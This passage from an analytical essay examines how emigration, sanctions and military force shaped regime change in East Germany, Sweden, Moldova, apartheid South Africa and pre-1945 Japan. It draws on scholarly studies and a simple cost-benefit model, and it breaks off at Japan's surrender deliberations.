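In May 1989 Hungary's reforming Communist government began to take down the fence along its border with Austria. East Germans could go to Hungary on holiday, and thousands waited there that summer for a chance to cross. On 11 September Hungary let them through, and more than 10,000 left within three days. Others climbed into the grounds of the West German embassy in Prague. The East German government agreed to let them leave by train through its own territory, so that it could claim to be expelling them. When some of the trains came through Dresden on the night of 4 October, thousands of people tried to reach the station and fought with the police.

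In Leipzig, a small group had met for years at St Nicholas Church on Mondays to pray for peace. In early September some attendees began to demonstrate outside, and many chanted "We want out". Others soon replied "We're staying here". Activists later told Hirschman that this reply meant both that they would stay despite disliking conditions and that the government would not get rid of them.

On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig past armed police, soldiers and factory militias. Many marchers feared a massacre like the one in Beijing four months earlier. But local party officials had no clear orders from Berlin and held their forces back. More than 100,000 people marched the following Monday.

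The roughly 350,000 Soviet troops in East Germany stayed in their barracks this time. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had already let Poland and Hungary abandon one-party rule, and he had publicly encouraged reform when he visited East Berlin that month. On 17 October the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, forced out the country's leader, Erich Honecker.

East Germans kept leaving. At the start of November Czechoslovakia let them cross directly into West Germany, and tens of thousands did. Honecker's successors drafted a new travel rule to bring the exodus under control. On 9 November Günter Schabowski, a member of the Politburo, announced it at a press conference and mistakenly said it took effect immediately. Crowds gathered at the Berlin checkpoints, and the guards opened the gates that night. The government began talks with the opposition on 7 December, East Germans voted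 freely in March 1990, and their state joined West Germany in October.

### Why exit and voice grew together

Detlef Pollack, a sociologist in Leipzig, pointed out that these events conflicted with Hirschman's theory. If exit weakens voice, the protests should have shrunk as the borders opened. In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, Hirschman (1993) accepted that exit and voice had reinforced each other in 1989 after undermining each other for most of the state's history.

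Hirschman gave several reasons, which Gehlbach compares with the model. The government's failure to stop the flight "signaled a novel, serious, and general decline in state authority", so protest looked less dangerous. The departures also shook people who felt attached to the country and had until then kept quiet. They saw colleagues and neighbours disappear and concluded that somebody had to speak up. Gehlbach adds that the exodus, which Schabowski called "tormenting", may have become more painful to the leadership as the year went on. In the model, *r* fell, which makes people readier to organise.

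Other scholars emphasise what East Germans learned from watching each other. A citizen who hated the regime could not tell how many others did. In Susanne Lohmann's account, which *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) summarises, each Monday's turnout in Leipzig gave the public new information about how widespread discontent was and how the police would react. If more people came than expected and nobody shot them, others joined the next march. Lohmann found this pattern in five cycles of protest between 1989 and 1991. Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, argues that the mass departures started this process by giving protesters a common focus.

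Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim had earlier tested the relationship across East German counties and municipalities. According to Gehlbach, they found an inverted U, with protest greatest where emigration was moderate and lower where it was either light or very heavy. Very heavy emigration may have removed the people who would have organised protests. Hirschman could therefore have been right both times, although a correlation between places cannot rule out that some local grievance drove people both to leave and to march.

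Exit appears less effective when East Germany in 1953 is compared with East Germany in 1989. About 330,000 people moved west in 1953 and about 340,000 in 1989, and large crowds demonstrated in both years. The regime survived in 1953 because Soviet troops fought for it, and fell in 1989 when they did not. It had also survived the departure of some three million people before 1961. The 1989 exodus probably determined when the protests began and how fast they grew, but it could hardly have brought down a government that Moscow was still willing to defend.

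Pfaff goes further and suggests that people living under regimes with centralised power and heavy surveillance need some outside trigger before they mobilise. Poland's Solidarity movement grew to about ten million members in 1980 without a mass exodus. But Poland had an independent Church and a record of successful strikes, so it may not be the kind of regime he means.

Critics object to drawing a general lesson from East Germany because few dictatorships border a richer and freer state of the same nation. East Germans who reached West Germany automatically received citizenship, spoke the language and often had relatives there. Most East Germans could also watch West German television at home. Nobody else in the Soviet bloc had such an easy alternative.

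East Germany's rulers also had unusually little to gain by giving way. Polish and Hungarian Communists could allow free elections and hope to remain politicians in their own countries. A democratic and capitalist East Germany would have had no obvious reason to exist, so its leaders stood to lose the whole state. This helps explain why they resisted for so long and why their position collapsed so completely once people could leave. A ruler elsewhere would probably face a weaker threat of exit but could concede more safely.

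### Sweden's emigrants and the labour movement

Sweden was a poorer country, and its emigrants had to cross an ocean. About 1.3 million Swedes left between 1860 and 1920, mostly for the United States, a number equal to a quarter of the country's average population over that period. In *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, Karadja and Prawitz (2018) asked whether the places these emigrants left became more or less politically active.

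Harsh landlords might cause people both to emigrate and to protest, so a simple comparison of the two could mislead. Karadja and Prawitz therefore used the unusual frosts that ruined harvests between 1864 and 1867 and set off the first great wave of emigration. People who lived near one of the two main emigration ports could leave more cheaply, so the same frost caused more emigration there than far inland. Early emigrants then sent letters and prepaid tickets to their relatives, which kept the difference going for decades. By allowing separately for frost and for distance to a port, the researchers tried to isolate the emigration that came only from the combination of the two. Frosts outside the growing season, which did not harm crops, had no such effect.

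They found that where emigration was twice as high, membership of the trade unions and the Social Democratic Party was 2.3 percentage points higher between 1900 and 1920, a large difference for what was then a small movement. Ten per cent more emigration raised participation in the general strike of 1909 by about 0.3 points and the left's share of the vote by 1.2 points. Local spending on welfare was also higher in 1918, when the richest residents still had up to 40 votes each in local elections. This suggests that local elites were making concessions before they could be outvoted.

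Karadja and Prawitz's preferred explanation is that having a relative in America strengthened a worker's position at home. Employers routinely punished union members, and a worker who could leave had less to fear. Parliament repeatedly discussed restricting emigration, but a public commission that reported in 1913 recommended better conditions for ordinary Swedes instead (Karadja and Prawitz 2016, an earlier version of the paper). That recommendation is much closer to what Tiebout's followers would predict than anything East Germany did.

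The statistical result is in dispute, however. In a comment also titled *Exit, Voice and Political Change* (2022), Per Pettersson-Lidbom argues that the study ignores migration within Sweden, measures emigration with error and does not adequately control for other differences between places. He finds that correcting any one of several such problems makes the effect disappear. Karadja and Prawitz (2020), responding to an earlier version of the comment, maintained that their results hold under different ways of controlling for the frosts and for region, and that his stricter controls discard most of the variation the method needs.

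Even if its findings are right, the study cannot show that emigration brought democracy to Sweden as a whole, because it compares places within the country. The upper classes accepted equal voting rights at the end of 1918, just after revolution overthrew the German emperor. Sweden also allowed unions and opposition parties to operate. Easier exit can strengthen existing organisations, as in Gehlbach's model, without helping people who cannot form any.

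### What Moldovans learned abroad

Emigrants can also influence politics at home by telling people what they have seen. Many Moldovans left to find work after Russia's financial crisis of 1998. Some went to western Europe and others to Russia, which was less democratic. Mahmoud, Rapoport and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Labor Migration on the Diffusion of Democracy*, used this difference to separate the effect of political ideas from the effect of emigration itself. If only the money sent home or the absence of workers mattered, the destination should have made little difference to how people at home voted.

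In the later published version, Barsbai, Rapoport and colleagues conclude that the emigration strongly affected political preferences in Moldova and contributed to the fall of Europe's last Communist government. They attribute this to the information and attitudes that emigrants passed on. In April 2009 the Communists won 60 of the 101 seats in parliament, one short of the number they needed to choose the president. When the country voted again in July, they won 48 and lost power. A modest shift in opinion could have decided an election that close.

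But Moldova's Communists had come to power through an election and left after losing one, so they were not entrenched in the way East Germany's were. A dictatorship that ignores votes can also ignore a shift in how people vote, unless that shift changes what soldiers, officials or potential protesters are willing to do.

### Liberals who left Germany after 1848

*Exit and Voice* (Barsbai and Rapoport, 2026), a study still in progress, supports Hirschman's original worry with evidence from an earlier German emigration. In 1848 revolutionaries across the German states demanded elected government and national unity, but by 1851 the old rulers had regained control. About 600,000 Germans left for the United States between 1849 and 1854, including many disappointed liberals. The study investigates whether the Nazis later had more support in the places these emigrants had left.

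Across 242 Prussian counties, emigration one standard deviation higher in those years was associated with a Nazi vote share about 0.4 percentage points higher in 1928, after allowing for social conditions, earlier political preferences and local newspapers. The average share was 1.6 per cent, so this is an increase of roughly a quarter. Across about 3,300 towns, the comparable increase was 11 per cent. Emigration just before the revolution and just after 1854 had no such association, which suggests that it mattered who left in the revolutionary years.

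This evidence calls for caution, partly because passenger lists recorded the last place of residence for only 15 per cent of emigrants. A further test uses rainfall before the revolution and older emigrant networks, much as the Swedish study used frost and ports. Its estimate is similar in size but only weakly statistically significant. The association is also no stronger in places that had elected liberals in 1848, where one might expect the loss of liberals to matter most.

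The size of the effect is also easy to exaggerate. A description of a talk on the research, *Selective emigration after Germany's failed 1848 revolutions*, attributes 10 to 20 per cent of the Nazi vote in 1928 to this emigration, but the party was tiny then. For the election of March 1933, when the party won more than two-fifths of the vote, the town estimates imply that emigration one standard deviation higher was associated with only about 3 per cent more Nazi votes.

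Recent migration within Europe raises the same concern. Central and eastern European countries have lost about 9 per cent of their population to western Europe since 2004. Auer and Schaub (2024), in *Mass Emigration and the Erosion of Liberal Democracy*, find that the emigrants held more liberal values than the people who stayed, and that democracy deteriorated as they left. In *The Democratic Drain*, the political scientist Justin Gest describes how such emigration shrinks opposition coalitions and deprives civic groups of organisers and donors. Cause and effect may also run the other way, as Razin (2025), in *Voting with Their Feet*, finds in Israel and Europe that the erosion of democracy leads people to emigrate.

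The Swedish, Moldovan and German findings conflict less than they first seem to. Most Swedish emigrants left for land or better wages, so their departure did not especially shrink the opposition. Moldovan workers kept in touch with home. The German liberals of 1848 left because of their politics, and many expected never to return.

### What restrictions on emigration reveal

According to CDDRL, 79 per cent of autocracies restrict emigration, compared with 4 per cent of democracies. So many autocrats would be unlikely to restrict it if departures only rid them of enemies, which suggests that most see some kinds of exit as a danger or a loss.

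About four-fifths of autocracies restrict people from leaving, but this does not show that open borders would bring them down. The figure counts any restriction, from North Korea's nearly total ban to the refusal of passports to particular groups. Governments may want to keep conscripts, doctors or people who know secrets even if they do not fear a revolution. Autocracies also restrict most other freedoms, so limits on travel may be part of a general habit of control. And some autocracies with no restrictions have lasted a long time.

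Many restrictions on emigration let a government choose who leaves. When citizens must apply for an exit visa and face harassment for doing so, those who persist identify themselves as opponents. The government can then let them go while keeping skilled workers such as engineers. East Germany used its visas in this way, but it also used prison. Horz and Marbach (2020), in *Economic Opportunities, Emigration and Exit Prisoners*, compared occupations whose prospects in West Germany improved by different amounts. They found that as opportunities in the West grew, the East German authorities imprisoned more people for trying to cross the border. A more attractive neighbour thus led to more repression, at least while the regime could sustain it.

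### When departures weaken a ruler

In August 1994, after a riot on Havana's seafront, Fidel Castro announced that Cuban guards would no longer stop people who tried to leave by sea. More than 30,000 set out, many on home-made rafts. To end the crisis, the United States agreed to admit at least 20,000 Cubans a year, and Castro's government survived. Like Honecker, Castro faced an economic crisis, discontented citizens and a rich country nearby. But Castro decided when people could leave and when to stop them again, and his army and party remained loyal. Honecker lost control of emigration because Hungary let East Germans leave through its territory, and he could no longer count on Soviet troops.

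The effect of emigration depends as much on who leaves as on how many. Doctors, skilled workers and soldiers are hard to replace, so a ruler who refuses reform is harmed more when they leave. Losing active opponents does him little harm and may even make him safer, as Idrobo suspects is true of Venezuela's government. If machines did most of the work, a ruler might not need even skilled people. Those who stay also need a way to use the leverage that departures give them. Swedish workers had unions, and Leipzig's protesters had a church to meet in.

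Foreign governments that admit emigrants therefore cannot be sure whether they are weakening a dictator or helping him. Giving visas to a regime's engineers and officers probably harms it more than giving them to its dissidents, though the dissidents are usually in the greatest danger.

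## Did sanctions and isolation end apartheid?

Few black South Africans could hope to change their government by leaving, because it was already trying to strip them of citizenship and assign them to nominally independent "homelands". Outside pressure grew over three decades as foreign governments, sports bodies, companies and banks cut ties with South Africa. In 1994 its white rulers lost power in the country's first election open to everyone. The dispute is about whether they gave way because of the pressure or would have done so at about the same time without it.

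### A veto held by white voters

Whites made up about a fifth of the population when the National Party took office in 1948 and about an eighth by 1990, and they re-elected the party at every general election in between. Most of its support came from Afrikaners, who were descended mainly from Dutch settlers. *U.S. Sanctions on South Africa* (Conboy and Timmons 1987), a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, put their number at 3 million, compared with 1.5 million whites of English descent. More than 40 per cent of Afrikaner adults worked for the government, so majority rule threatened their jobs as well as their political control.

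In 1983, white voters approved a new constitution that added separate chambers of parliament for Indian South Africans and for people of mixed ancestry, whom the law called Coloured. The white chamber held 178 of the 308 seats, and a council under National Party control could settle disputes among the three chambers. Black Africans, roughly three-quarters of the population, had no chamber. The African National Congress (ANC), their oldest political movement, had been illegal since 1960.

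### Arms, oil and sport

Albert Luthuli, then the ANC's president, asked the world for an economic boycott in 1959. In March 1960 police shot dead 69 people at a protest in Sharpeville, and capital began to leave South Africa. Jennifer Davis recalls in *Squeezing Apartheid* (1993) that ten American banks, led by Chase Manhattan, provided $40 million in rescue loans. Even Davis, who had campaigned for sanctions since 1966, did not think they had been swift or overwhelmingly effective.

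In August 1963 the United Nations Security Council asked all states to stop selling arms to South Africa, but the embargo was voluntary and France continued to supply aircraft and submarines. Britain, France and the United States used their vetoes to block binding measures until November 1977, when the Council made the arms embargo mandatory. By then police had killed hundreds of people in the Soweto uprising, and the activist Steve Biko had died in custody. The three Western powers still refused economic sanctions.

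Davis reports that the arms embargo forced South Africa to pay up to double the normal price for black-market weapons and to keep flying outdated aircraft, which she thinks helped prevent it from winning its war in Angola. But the government also built up its own arms industry, which was exporting weapons by the 1980s.

Similarly, when Arab producers stopped selling oil to South Africa in 1973, multinational oil companies helped the government find other supplies. The country remained vulnerable because oil provided 80 per cent of its transport energy, according to the Overseas Development Institute. South Africa paid heavily to avoid a shortage. President P. W. Botha said in 1986 that oil had cost the country as much as 22 billion rand extra between 1973 and 1984.

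Sporting and academic isolation cost almost nothing. The International Olympic Committee kept South Africa out of the 1964 Games and expelled it in 1970, and in 1977 Commonwealth governments agreed to discourage sporting contact. In 1965, nearly 500 British academics pledged not to take posts at South African universities. Many white South Africans cared intensely about rugby and cricket, so supporters of the boycotts expected them to hurt morale. According to the public-choice theory of sanctions, even a boycott with little financial cost can also encourage a regime's opponents.

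### The banks refuse to renew their loans

Foreign money had financed much of South Africa's growth. It supplied 24.5 per cent of gross domestic investment in 1975–76 but only 2 per cent during the unrest of 1977. When it returned in the early 1980s, it was mostly short-term loans, because direct investment looked too risky. This made the country more vulnerable, since banks could get their money back within months by declining to renew loans, whereas a manufacturer could not quickly move a factory.

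Black townships had been in revolt since September 1984, and in July 1985 the government declared a state of emergency. At the end of that month Chase Manhattan announced that it would not renew its South African loans as they fell due. Other banks followed, because the last to withdraw might find no dollars left. Investors expected Botha to announce major reforms in a speech that August, but he defiantly offered very little. The rand fell to about 35 US cents. On 1 September the government suspended repayment of about $14 billion of the country's foreign debt, which totalled $23.5 billion by Davis's figure. Its creditors later agreed to spread the repayments over several years but lent little new money.

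No government had ordered Chase to act. The revolt had made South African loans riskier, and churches, universities and city governments in the United States were threatening to take their business away from banks that made them. It is therefore doubtful whether the most damaging financial blow of the period counts as a sanction.

Campaigners put similar pressure on companies. By the end of 1991, 28 American states, 25 counties and 91 cities had taken economic action against firms that invested in South Africa, and some favoured firms that did not when making their own purchases. About 200 American companies gave up their investments there during the 1980s. But many continued to sell through licences and distributors, and some sold their assets cheaply to local white businessmen, as Conciliation Resources, a peacebuilding organisation, points out. Conboy and Timmons add that the new owners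 no longer had to follow the code under which American companies had funded programmes for black communities.

In October 1986 Congress passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act over President Reagan's veto. It banned new American investment and bank loans, sales to the police and army, and imports of South African coal, iron, steel, uranium and farm products. It still allowed imports of diamonds, strategic minerals and gold other than coins, although gold often brought in 40 to 50 per cent of South Africa's foreign exchange. According to figures compiled by Richard Knight and cited by the political scientist Joshua Busby on the blog Duck of Minerva, American imports from South Africa fell by 35 per cent between 1985 and 1987 but rose by 14 per cent in 1988. American exports to South Africa grew by 40 per cent between 1985 and 1988.

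### From backlash to negotiation

The first political results were bad for reformers. In the whites-only election of May 1987, the National Party increased its control of parliament, and the Conservative Party, which thought Botha had already conceded too much, became the official opposition with an estimated 43 per cent of the Afrikaner vote. Conboy and Timmons concluded that sanctions had rallied whites behind the government and stopped reform.

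Their own report also describes a ruling group losing its conviction. The chairman of the Broederbond, a secret society to which most leading Afrikaners belonged, met ANC leaders in New York in June 1986. That October the main Afrikaner church declared apartheid unacceptable on Christian grounds. The following March, 27 professors at Stellenbosch, the university that had supplied apartheid with much of its theory, resigned from the National Party and demanded an end to all discriminatory laws. One of them, the economist Sampie Terreblanche, denied that sanctions had prompted this and called them disastrous for reform.

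F. W. de Klerk replaced Botha as party leader in February 1989 and as president later that year. On 2 February 1990 he legalised the ANC and the Communist Party, and nine days later he released Nelson Mandela after 27 years in prison. Parliament repealed the main apartheid laws in 1991, and President Bush lifted most American sanctions that July.

De Klerk's National Party then lost a by-election to the Conservatives, and in March 1992 he asked white voters whether he should continue negotiating. His campaign warned that a No would bring back sanctions and isolation, while South Africa's cricketers were in Australia playing in their first World Cup. Nearly 69 per cent of voters said Yes. In April 1994 South Africans of every race voted, and the ANC won 63 per cent of the vote and the National Party 20 per cent.

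The settlement let whites keep some of what they had. The interim constitution guaranteed a share of the cabinet to any party with at least 5 per cent of the seats, and de Klerk became one of two deputy presidents. Civil servants kept their jobs and pensions, and people who had committed political crimes could apply for amnesty. These guarantees raised *K*, the value of conceding, in the earlier inequality *V* − *C* < *K*, while sanctions affected only *C*, the cost of refusing.

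### Comparing the cost of lost trade with the cost of lost loans

Davis quotes a bankers' study that put the cost of sanctions between 1985 and 1989 at $32 billion to $40 billion, including $11 billion in net capital outflows and $4 billion in lost exports. The South African economy then produced roughly $80 billion to $100 billion a year, so the total cost averaged 6 to 10 per cent of output over the five years, and lost exports about 1 per cent. Critics who think sanctions did little damage and supporters who think they did a great deal are partly looking at different parts of the same estimate.

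The loss of loans did more damage because it limited growth. A country that cannot borrow abroad has to earn more foreign currency than it spends, especially if it is also repaying old debts. When its economy speeds up, firms and households buy more imports, and foreign currency runs short. South Africa's government therefore had to restrain growth to pay its creditors. Average growth fell from more than 3 per cent a year in the 1970s to 1.3 per cent in the 1980s.

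Sanctions and bank withdrawals account for only part of that fall. De Klerk wrote in his autobiography that sanctions had done serious damage, and he accepted an estimate of about 1.5 percentage points of lost growth a year. Over ten years, a loss of that size would leave the economy about 14 per cent smaller than it would otherwise have been. But the price of gold had also dropped, from an average of $613 an ounce in 1980 to around $350. If gold accounted for 40 to 50 per cent of the country's foreign exchange earnings, this drop alone would have reduced those earnings by about a fifth. Going by the bankers' figure and exports of $12.4 billion a year, sanctions reduced exports by about 6 per cent.

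Trade sanctions were weak partly because exporters found ways round them. For example, South Africa lost its largest foreign market for rock lobster under the 1986 Act, but its distributors soon found new markets for almost 70 per cent of these exports, though at a lower price. According to Conboy and Timmons, black fishermen bore most of the loss.

Private lenders had another advantage over governments. A government that imposes sanctions has to persuade its target that it will lift them in return for a concession. Bankers made no political demand, and they didn't have to persuade South Africa that they would resume lending, because they would want to lend again once the country looked stable. By the late 1980s it was hard to see how South Africa could become stable without a political settlement.

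### Levy's case for the collapse of communism

The economist Philip Levy (1999), in *Sanctions on South Africa*, concludes that the role of sanctions was "probably very small" and that other events explain the settlement better. His main reasons are that the sanctions had limited economic impact and that several years passed between the measures of the mid-1980s and the political change. In 1988, two years before Mandela's release, the economy grew by 4.2 per cent. Even the banks were relenting by October 1989, when they agreed to a third and more generous repayment schedule.

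The Cold War did wind down shortly before February 1990. The ANC was allied to the South African Communist Party and got weapons and training from the Soviet Union. Many whites feared that majority rule would mean a communist dictatorship and the loss of their property, and de Klerk wrote that they were willing to bear the cost of sanctions to avoid it. In December 1988 Cuba agreed to withdraw its troops from Angola, and South Africa agreed to leave Namibia. A year later communist governments were falling across eastern Europe. The ANC could no longer expect Soviet help and had less reason to want a Soviet-style economy, so each side had more to gain from talking. The blog The African File recounts that de Klerk cited both the end of communism in Europe and the violence in South Africa when he legalised the ANC.

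Levy allows that sanctions had a psychological effect but thinks it was far too small to tip the balance. The same inequality shows what he has to assume. Suppose that keeping apartheid was worth 100 to the government and that sanctions cost it 10. While whites expected a Soviet-backed dictatorship, conceding might have been worth only 20, and sanctions of that size could make no difference. If the end of the Cold War raised the value of conceding to 120, the government would have negotiated with or without sanctions. But if it rose only to 95, sanctions were decisive, because 95 is more than 90 and less than 100. In general they were decisive if

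*V* − *C* < *K* < *V*.

Small sanctions can therefore matter if other events have already brought a government close to conceding. But the smaller the sanctions, the closer the government must already be for them to matter, which favours Levy's view.

Neither Levy nor the supporters of sanctions can observe the case that would settle the matter.

| | Soviet bloc still backing the ANC | Soviet bloc in collapse |
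|---|---|---|
| **Light foreign pressure** | Before 1985: white rule continued | Never happened |
| **Heavy foreign pressure** | 1985–88: limited reforms and secret talks | 1989–94: negotiated end of white rule |

Levy's argument depends on the claim that a South Africa with full access to foreign loans would still have negotiated once the Soviet threat was gone. Supporters of sanctions have to show that such a government would have used its better finances to hold out for years longer or to offer black South Africans much less. They do not have to show that sanctions would have succeeded while the Soviet Union was strong.

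The timing of the first contacts helps the supporters a little. The justice minister, Kobie Coetsee, visited Mandela in hospital in November 1985, two months after the debt standstill, when tens of thousands of Cuban soldiers were still in Angola. Regular talks between Mandela and a team of officials began in May 1988, well before the Berlin Wall fell. The collapse of communism therefore cannot explain why these conversations started, though it may explain why they produced results. The American trade sanctions cannot explain the 1985 meeting either, because Congress passed them a year later.

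Both leaders had an interest in what they said about sanctions, which makes their testimony less useful. Mandela was raising money from American audiences in 1990 when he told them that their pressure had won the ANC's legalisation "beyond any reasonable doubt". De Klerk, who had an obvious interest in appearing to have acted freely, said in 2010 that sanctions had merely kept the government "on our toes". But in the same interview he said he thought that not changing course would have led to complete isolation, no exports, no landing rights for South African aircraft, and something like civil war. A government decides whether to make a concession by comparing it with what it expects to happen if it refuses. If de Klerk expected that future in 1989, the sanctions he feared may have mattered more than those already imposed, and estimates of past costs would miss this.

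### Revolt and the cost of apartheid itself

Outside pressure was heaviest when black South Africans were already resisting. Capital left after Sharpeville, after Soweto and again in 1985. The United Democratic Front, a coalition of churches, unions and civic groups, had more than a million members, and residents of many townships refused to pay rent and drove out local councillors. Around 300,000 black miners went on strike in August 1987. Without the revolt, Chase would have had much less reason to stop lending and Congress much less reason to pass the Act. Davis herself presents sanctions as support for a struggle inside the country that nobody expected sanctions to win alone.

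Apartheid was also failing to meet its own aims. Its planners had meant most black people to live in the homelands and come to the cities only as temporary labour, but industry needed a settled and skilled workforce, which the government's schools for black children had made scarce. The government legalised black trade unions in 1979, partly hoping to control them, and they became one of its strongest opponents. In 1986 it abolished the pass laws, which had restricted where black people could live and work, after failing for decades to stop migration to the cities. Throughout this period, the whites available to fill the army, the police and skilled jobs made up a shrinking share of the population.

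These pressures lowered *V*, the value of keeping the system, and would have continued without any foreign action. They probably made the end of apartheid likely sooner or later. But the army was still undefeated in 1990, and the government could have ruled by force for some time. The financial squeeze gave it a reason to settle early, and the Soviet collapse made settling less frightening. Trade sanctions seem to have contributed least, except as a sign of how much worse the isolation could become.

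### How often sanctions succeed elsewhere

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) is the best-known record of other cases. Hufbauer, Schott and Kimberly Elliott found in the early 1980s that sanctions had achieved their aims in about a third of cases, and the share stayed about the same as their list grew from 103 episodes in the 1985 edition to 174 in the third. They score each episode from 1 to 4 on how far the target did what the sanctioning side wanted and on how much sanctions contributed, then multiply the two scores and count 9 or more as a success. A case with a 3 on both therefore counts as a success, even if sanctions were only one cause among several.

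Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 40 successes among the 115 cases in Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott's second edition and accepted only five. He attributed 18 of the others to the direct or indirect use of force. In eight he found no evidence that the target had made the demanded concession. Six were trade disputes, which he does not count as economic sanctions, and three were too unclear to judge. His reclassification lowered the success rate from 34 per cent to about 4.

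The five remaining successes were mostly minor. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud*, a summary of the article, mentions Canada's decision in 1979 not to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem, and calls India's pressure on Nepal in 1989 the most substantial success. Robert Pape argues that nationalism makes people willing to suffer for their country's policies, and that a modern state can find substitutes for what it loses or shift the burden onto groups without political power. South Africa made fuel from coal and shifted some of the burden onto its lobster fishermen.

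Elliott replied in 1998 that Pape had misunderstood the purpose of her team's research, which was to ask whether sanctions contributed to an outcome, not whether they caused it. Pape defended his findings in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (1998). The political scientist David Baldwin suggested that the two sides were talking about different things, and the South African case supports his view. We can say with some confidence that sanctions contributed to the end of apartheid, but Pape asks whether any more credible explanation exists, and Levy's is a candidate.

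Pape's question is right for a government that wants to know whether it can rely on sanctions alone, but too strict for one deciding whether to add them to other pressures, as most governments do. But a score for "contribution" depends heavily on the scorer's judgement, and nobody can check it against a South Africa that faced no sanctions.

The newest release of the Global Sanctions Data Base contains 1,794 cases from 1950 to the end of 2025, but the most recent breakdown of results uses the previous release, which has 1,547 cases to 2023. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024) report in *Economic Sanctions* that 455 of these cases aimed to defend human rights. Of those, about 40 per cent had ended in total or partial success, 5 per cent in a negotiated settlement and 15 per cent in failure, and the remaining 40 per cent were still in force. Efforts to destabilise a government failed more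 often than they succeeded. The New York Times (2022), using an earlier release, reported that sanctions had completely achieved about 35 per cent of their objectives.

These rates look much better than Pape's, but they rest largely on the public statements of the governments that imposed the sanctions. A government that has tired of a policy may prefer to declare success. The rates also depend on how unfinished cases are counted. Sanctions succeeded in two-thirds of the human-rights cases that had ended, but in only two-fifths of all human-rights cases. Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues (2025) find in *The Global Sanctions Data Base* that governments seldom lift sanctions once they have imposed them.

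### The threats that work leave no sanctions behind

All these success rates count only sanctions that a government imposed. Most governments threaten sanctions first, and a target that would give way under them often does better to give way before they start. So the targets that ignore the threat are disproportionately those prepared to endure the sanctions.

Counting only imposed sanctions can understate how often sanctions policy works, because some targets give in to the threat alone. Suppose a government threatens 100 others and 40 comply. It imposes sanctions on the remaining 60, and 15 of those give way. The success rate is 25 per cent for imposed sanctions but 55 per cent once threats are included. These figures are invented but close to the real ones. Felbermayr and colleagues cite research in which targets changed their policies in more than half of cases when threats were counted.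 They add that failed sanctions may still be worth imposing, because they make the next threat more believable. Some governments presumably never provoke even a threat, and no data set can include them.

This selection problem also limits what can be inferred from the higher figure about entrenched rulers. Many of the successful threats concerned trade rules or other matters that a government can concede without endangering itself. A ruler who is asked to give up power will usually ignore the threat, as South Africa's government did for more than twenty years. For such rulers, the lower success rate among imposed sanctions is the better guide. Even that rate may be too optimistic, since many of those sanctions were imposed to win much smaller concessions than majority rule.

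### What was unusual about South Africa

South Africa's white rulers faced competitive elections among whites and could lose their seats if white voters tired of isolation. In 1992 they could also ask those voters to approve a settlement. Felbermayr and colleagues cite a study by Caetano and others which finds that targets of sanctions comply more often when they are more democratic and politically volatile. The study also finds that compliance is more likely under financial than trade sanctions, which fits what happened after 1985.

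South Africa also depended on a few customers and lenders. In the mid-1980s six countries, all democracies where campaigners could organise, bought 78 per cent of its exports. Russia had more alternatives after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Yalcin and colleagues estimate that the new sanctions reduced Russia's trade with the countries that imposed them by about 24 per cent relative to its trade with other countries. China and India together bought nearly 75 per cent of its crude oil exports in early 2023, up from 26 per cent in 2021.

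*International Economic Sanctions* (2025), an overview, identifies three conditions for effective sanctions. Senders must be able to impose economic losses on the target without suffering more than they can bear, credibly promise to stop when it complies, and limit its access to other markets. South Africa's opponents could limit its access only in finance, where a few large banks could cut off most of the supply of credit. Their promise to stop was unusually credible because the ANC had led the call for sanctions and could ask for their removal. Later opponents of other governments have rarely had a movement at home strong enough both to make the country ungovernable and to negotiate for most of its people.

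Iraq had almost none of this. The UN imposed almost total sanctions in 1990, and within about five years the economy had shrunk by nearly half. Saddam Hussein had no electorate to consult and no organised opposition to bargain with, and he could expect prison or death if he lost power. He stayed in office until American and British troops removed him in 2003.

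## Does military force change the rules or only the ruler?

Twelve years of sanctions failed to remove Saddam Hussein, but an invading army took Baghdad in three weeks. Armies are clearly better than embargoes at removing rulers, but it is much less certain that they change how a country makes decisions afterwards. People who believe they do usually cite Japan, whose army and navy could bring down any cabinet they disliked before 1945 and lost that power completely under American occupation.

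### How the services could block a cabinet

Japan's constitution of 1889 put the armed forces under the emperor, and the chiefs of staff reported to him, not to the prime minister. A cabinet still needed an army minister and a navy minister, and from 1900 both had to be serving generals or admirals. Serving officers depended on their service for orders and promotion, so the army could tell its minister to resign and every other eligible officer to refuse the job. It did this in December 1912, when a cabinet would not pay for two new divisions. After public protests, the government opened both posts to reserve officers in 1913. No reserve officer ever took one, but a prime minister facing a boycott could now offer the post to one.

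On 26 February 1936, young officers led about 1,400 soldiers into central Tokyo and murdered the finance minister and two other senior figures. The emperor insisted that the army suppress the mutiny, and it did within four days. The army's leaders then profited from the fear the mutiny had caused. In May the cabinet of Hirota Kōki restored the rule that the army and navy ministers must be active-duty officers, on the grounds that generals who had sympathised with the rebels might otherwise return to politics from the reserve.

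The army used the rule within a year. When Hirota's cabinet fell in January 1937, the emperor asked a retired general, Ugaki Kazushige, to form the next one. Ugaki had abolished four divisions as army minister in the 1920s, and many officers had not forgiven him. The army supplied no minister, and Ugaki gave up within days. In July 1940 the army minister resigned from the cabinet of Admiral Yonai Mitsumasa, who opposed an alliance with Nazi Germany. The army named no successor, and the cabinet fell. The next government signed a pact with Germany and Italy that September.

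The navy had the same power, so the two services had to accommodate each other. A statement of national policy in 1936 endorsed both the army's ambitions on the Asian mainland and the navy's in the south. Changing the prime minister had little effect on this arrangement. General Tōjō Hideki, who had taken Japan into war with the United States, lost office in July 1944 after American forces captured Saipan, but the war went on for another year under two more prime ministers.

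### The deadlock of August 1945

By the summer of 1945 an American blockade had cut off most of Japan's imports and bombers had burned most of its large cities. On 26 July the Allies called for the unconditional surrender of Japan's armed forces. Japan's response depended on a council that acted only when it was unanimous. Its six members were the prime minister, the foreign minister, the two service ministers and the two chiefs of staff.

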